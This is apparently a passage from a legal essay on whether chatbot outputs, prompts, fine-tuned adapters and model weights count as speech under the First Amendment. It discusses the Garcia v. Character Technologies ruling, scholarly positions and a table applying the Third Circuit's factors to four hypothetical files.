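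Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that AI output deserves protection, largely because of users' rights. People have a right to read things regardless of who or what wrote them. Volokh has pointed out that the First Amendment protects Americans who want to read foreign propaganda or the works of dead authors, whether or not the foreign government or dead author has rights. People also use chatbots to write their own letters, jokes and campaign leaflets. The three scholars think developers may have rights in the output as well.

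The two sides are closer than Salib's title suggests. He accepts that people have a constitutional interest in listening to a speaker who has no rights, and in using tools that help them speak, such as loudspeakers. But he thinks courts should review restrictions on listening and tools more leniently than restrictions on speaking. If Volokh and his colleagues are right, a ban on particular answers would usually face strict scrutiny.

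Atkinson and colleagues go further than Salib, arguing that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users generally have at most a weak right to receive it. But they accept that the output is more likely to be protected the more closely a person directs it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people deliberately produce with a model, even if it doesn't come out quite as they intended.

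Salib argues that a chatbot's answer isn't the user's speech. That is convincing for a man who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. He has written only the question, so he has to rely on a right to receive information. But a novelist who prompts a chatbot for a chapter, rewrites half of it and publishes it under her name is speaking, with the software as her tool, and the argument isn't convincing in her case.

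### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on this question came from a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III. He used Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app, fell in love with one of the characters and killed himself in February 2024, moments after last talking to it. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots said.

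In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote on 21 May 2025 that "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of the company's chatbots was speech. She did let the company rely on its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young male customers. But the company had compared its chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words that a language model strings together communicate ideas.

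Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *NetChoice*. Barrett had asked whether a social media company makes an expressive choice of its own if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts those are. Conway had a similar doubt about Character.AI's output.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that strung-together words are obviously speech and that the real question is whose speech they are. He thought the defendants had given up some of their best arguments by relying on listeners' rights instead of claiming to be publishers. He was also uncomfortable celebrating a right to listen when the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE called Conway's reliance on Barrett misplaced. CDT and EFF's *Brief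 of Amici Curiae* (2025) also supported an immediate appeal. By contrast, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told Conway that the output lacked human intent and urged her not to dismiss the case before hearing evidence.

Goldman is surely right that English sentences look like speech, but the possible speakers are the ones Salib has already ruled out. The ruling is weak authority for either side because it came from a trial court at an early stage, and Conway expressly left the question open. The parties then settled on 7 January 2026, according to a later order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026), so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

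Conway also let Garcia's product liability claims go ahead for defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for the ideas the characters expressed. Legislators could likewise regulate how a service works without deciding whether its answers are speech. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does, and designing an app is expressive too. His objection is persuasive for a chatbot's personality but less so for a missing button to report abuse.

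Newer disputes may not settle whether prompts, fine-tunes and weights count as speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test of whether states can make AI companies disclose information. A ruling on that would concern what a company must say about its models, not whether it may publish their weights.

### Why protected answers would not settle the status of weights

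Even if the Supreme Court decided that chatbots' answers are fully protected speech, a developer who wanted to publish weights would still have to show that restricting the file restricts the answers. Rozenshtein uses the example of a video game. The government can't ban the sale of a game, even if the object code on the disc isn't speech, because players would lose the game. But most people who use AI use a hosted or closed model. If a state banned only the release of weights, they could still ask the same questions and get the same answers.

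Courts sometimes protect the means of producing speech, even when those means are not themselves speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used because it singled out the press. A ban on models that produce criticism of the government would fail for a similar reason, as the Lawfare article accepts. A rule on models that can attack power stations is much less like regulating the press.

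People who can't get comparable help without downloading a model would have a better claim, because a ban on publishing weights affects what they can write. For example, hosted models may refuse to help a novelist with violent or sexual scenes, and a lawyer may be unable to send a client's papers to an AI company. A legislature could reduce this problem by restricting only models with exceptional abilities.

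A ruling that a model's answers are not protected speech also wouldn't settle whether its weights are. Paradis bases his argument on the human writing that went into a model, so the argument would still apply if a court decided that nothing the model produces is speech.

### Four files under the five factors

The Third Circuit devised its five factors for computer code, and its opinion on gun files does not mention weights. But the judges noted that design files may not fit the division between source code and object code, so they would probably use the same approach for other unfamiliar files, such as weights. Suppose someone posts four files on a public website and a state bans each one. The first is a short prompt in English, the second a Python script that trains a model, the third an adapter made only to produce sexual images of one real child, and the fourth the weights of a general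 language model.

| | Written prompt | Training script | Abuse-image adapter | General base weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Ordinary English | Source code | Numbers for a machine | Numbers for a machine |
| Use | People read it, edit it and give it to a model | Engineers read it, change it and run it | Offenders load it to make pictures | Most people run them, and some researchers study them |
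| Who communicates with whom | One user with another, then a user with a model | One programmer with another, then with a computer | Its maker with other people's software | The developer with other people's software |
| Purpose | To share a technique and get an output | To explain a method and carry it out | To make illegal pictures | To perform many tasks, including writing |
| What it communicates | A request | A training method | Nothing until software runs it, then a child's likeness | Nothing that a reader can identify without running or analysing them |
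| Does the First Amendment cover it? | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| How firm is the answer? | Firm | Firm | Firm that the ban stands, less so on coverage | A guess |
| Under *Junger* | Still yes | Yes, with less to prove | Possibly, but the ban still stands | Possibly |

A posted prompt clearly counts as speech because people can read it and learn from it. The law on manuals would then decide whether the state could punish the person who posted it. Coverage is less certain if someone only types the prompt into a model at home, because the Second Circuit held in Corley's case that commands to a computer are never protected. It is also less certain for prompts that software generates, some of which are strings of characters that mean nothing to a reader.

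The training script resembles the programs that Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. Under the Third Circuit's test, whoever posts it would have to describe who reads it and what they learn. Under *Junger*, it would be enough to show that the file is source code. Mark and Scher add that a script a company keeps for commercial use might get less protection than one a professor publishes.

Paradis's argument about curation is in one way stronger for the adapter than for a general model, because a person who picks 20 photographs by hand exercises more personal judgement over each one than a company does over each of the billions of web pages it collects. That judgement wouldn't protect the adapter's maker, however. The Constitution doesn't protect sexual images of real children, and a file that exists only to make them would have no better claim to protection. But an adapter that draws a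 politician in the style of a newspaper cartoon has a lawful expressive purpose, and a court might well decide that the First Amendment covers it. The file format alone therefore can't determine whether an adapter is protected.

Whether base weights count as speech could depend on who sues. A university laboratory that publishes a small model with a paper could name the scientists who will examine the weights and explain what it wants to show them. A company that releases a model to win customers would find this harder. Salib notes that the First Amendment doesn't protect foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States would struggle to bring a claim at all. Americans who wanted to download its model would have to sue over their own right to receive it.

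*Junger* might help protect prompts, fine-tunes and weights as speech, but the Sixth Circuit ruled only on source code. It called source code programmers' preferred way of communicating, and nobody could say that of weights. But on the Third Circuit's reading, the *Junger* court cared mainly about whether people could use the code expressively. Researchers can use weights that way, at least occasionally, so a judge who follows that reading could find that the First Amendment covers weights and require the state to justify its ban.

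The Supreme Court may choose between the two approaches. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Even if the justices say yes, developers would have to persuade a court that weights are code and communicate something.
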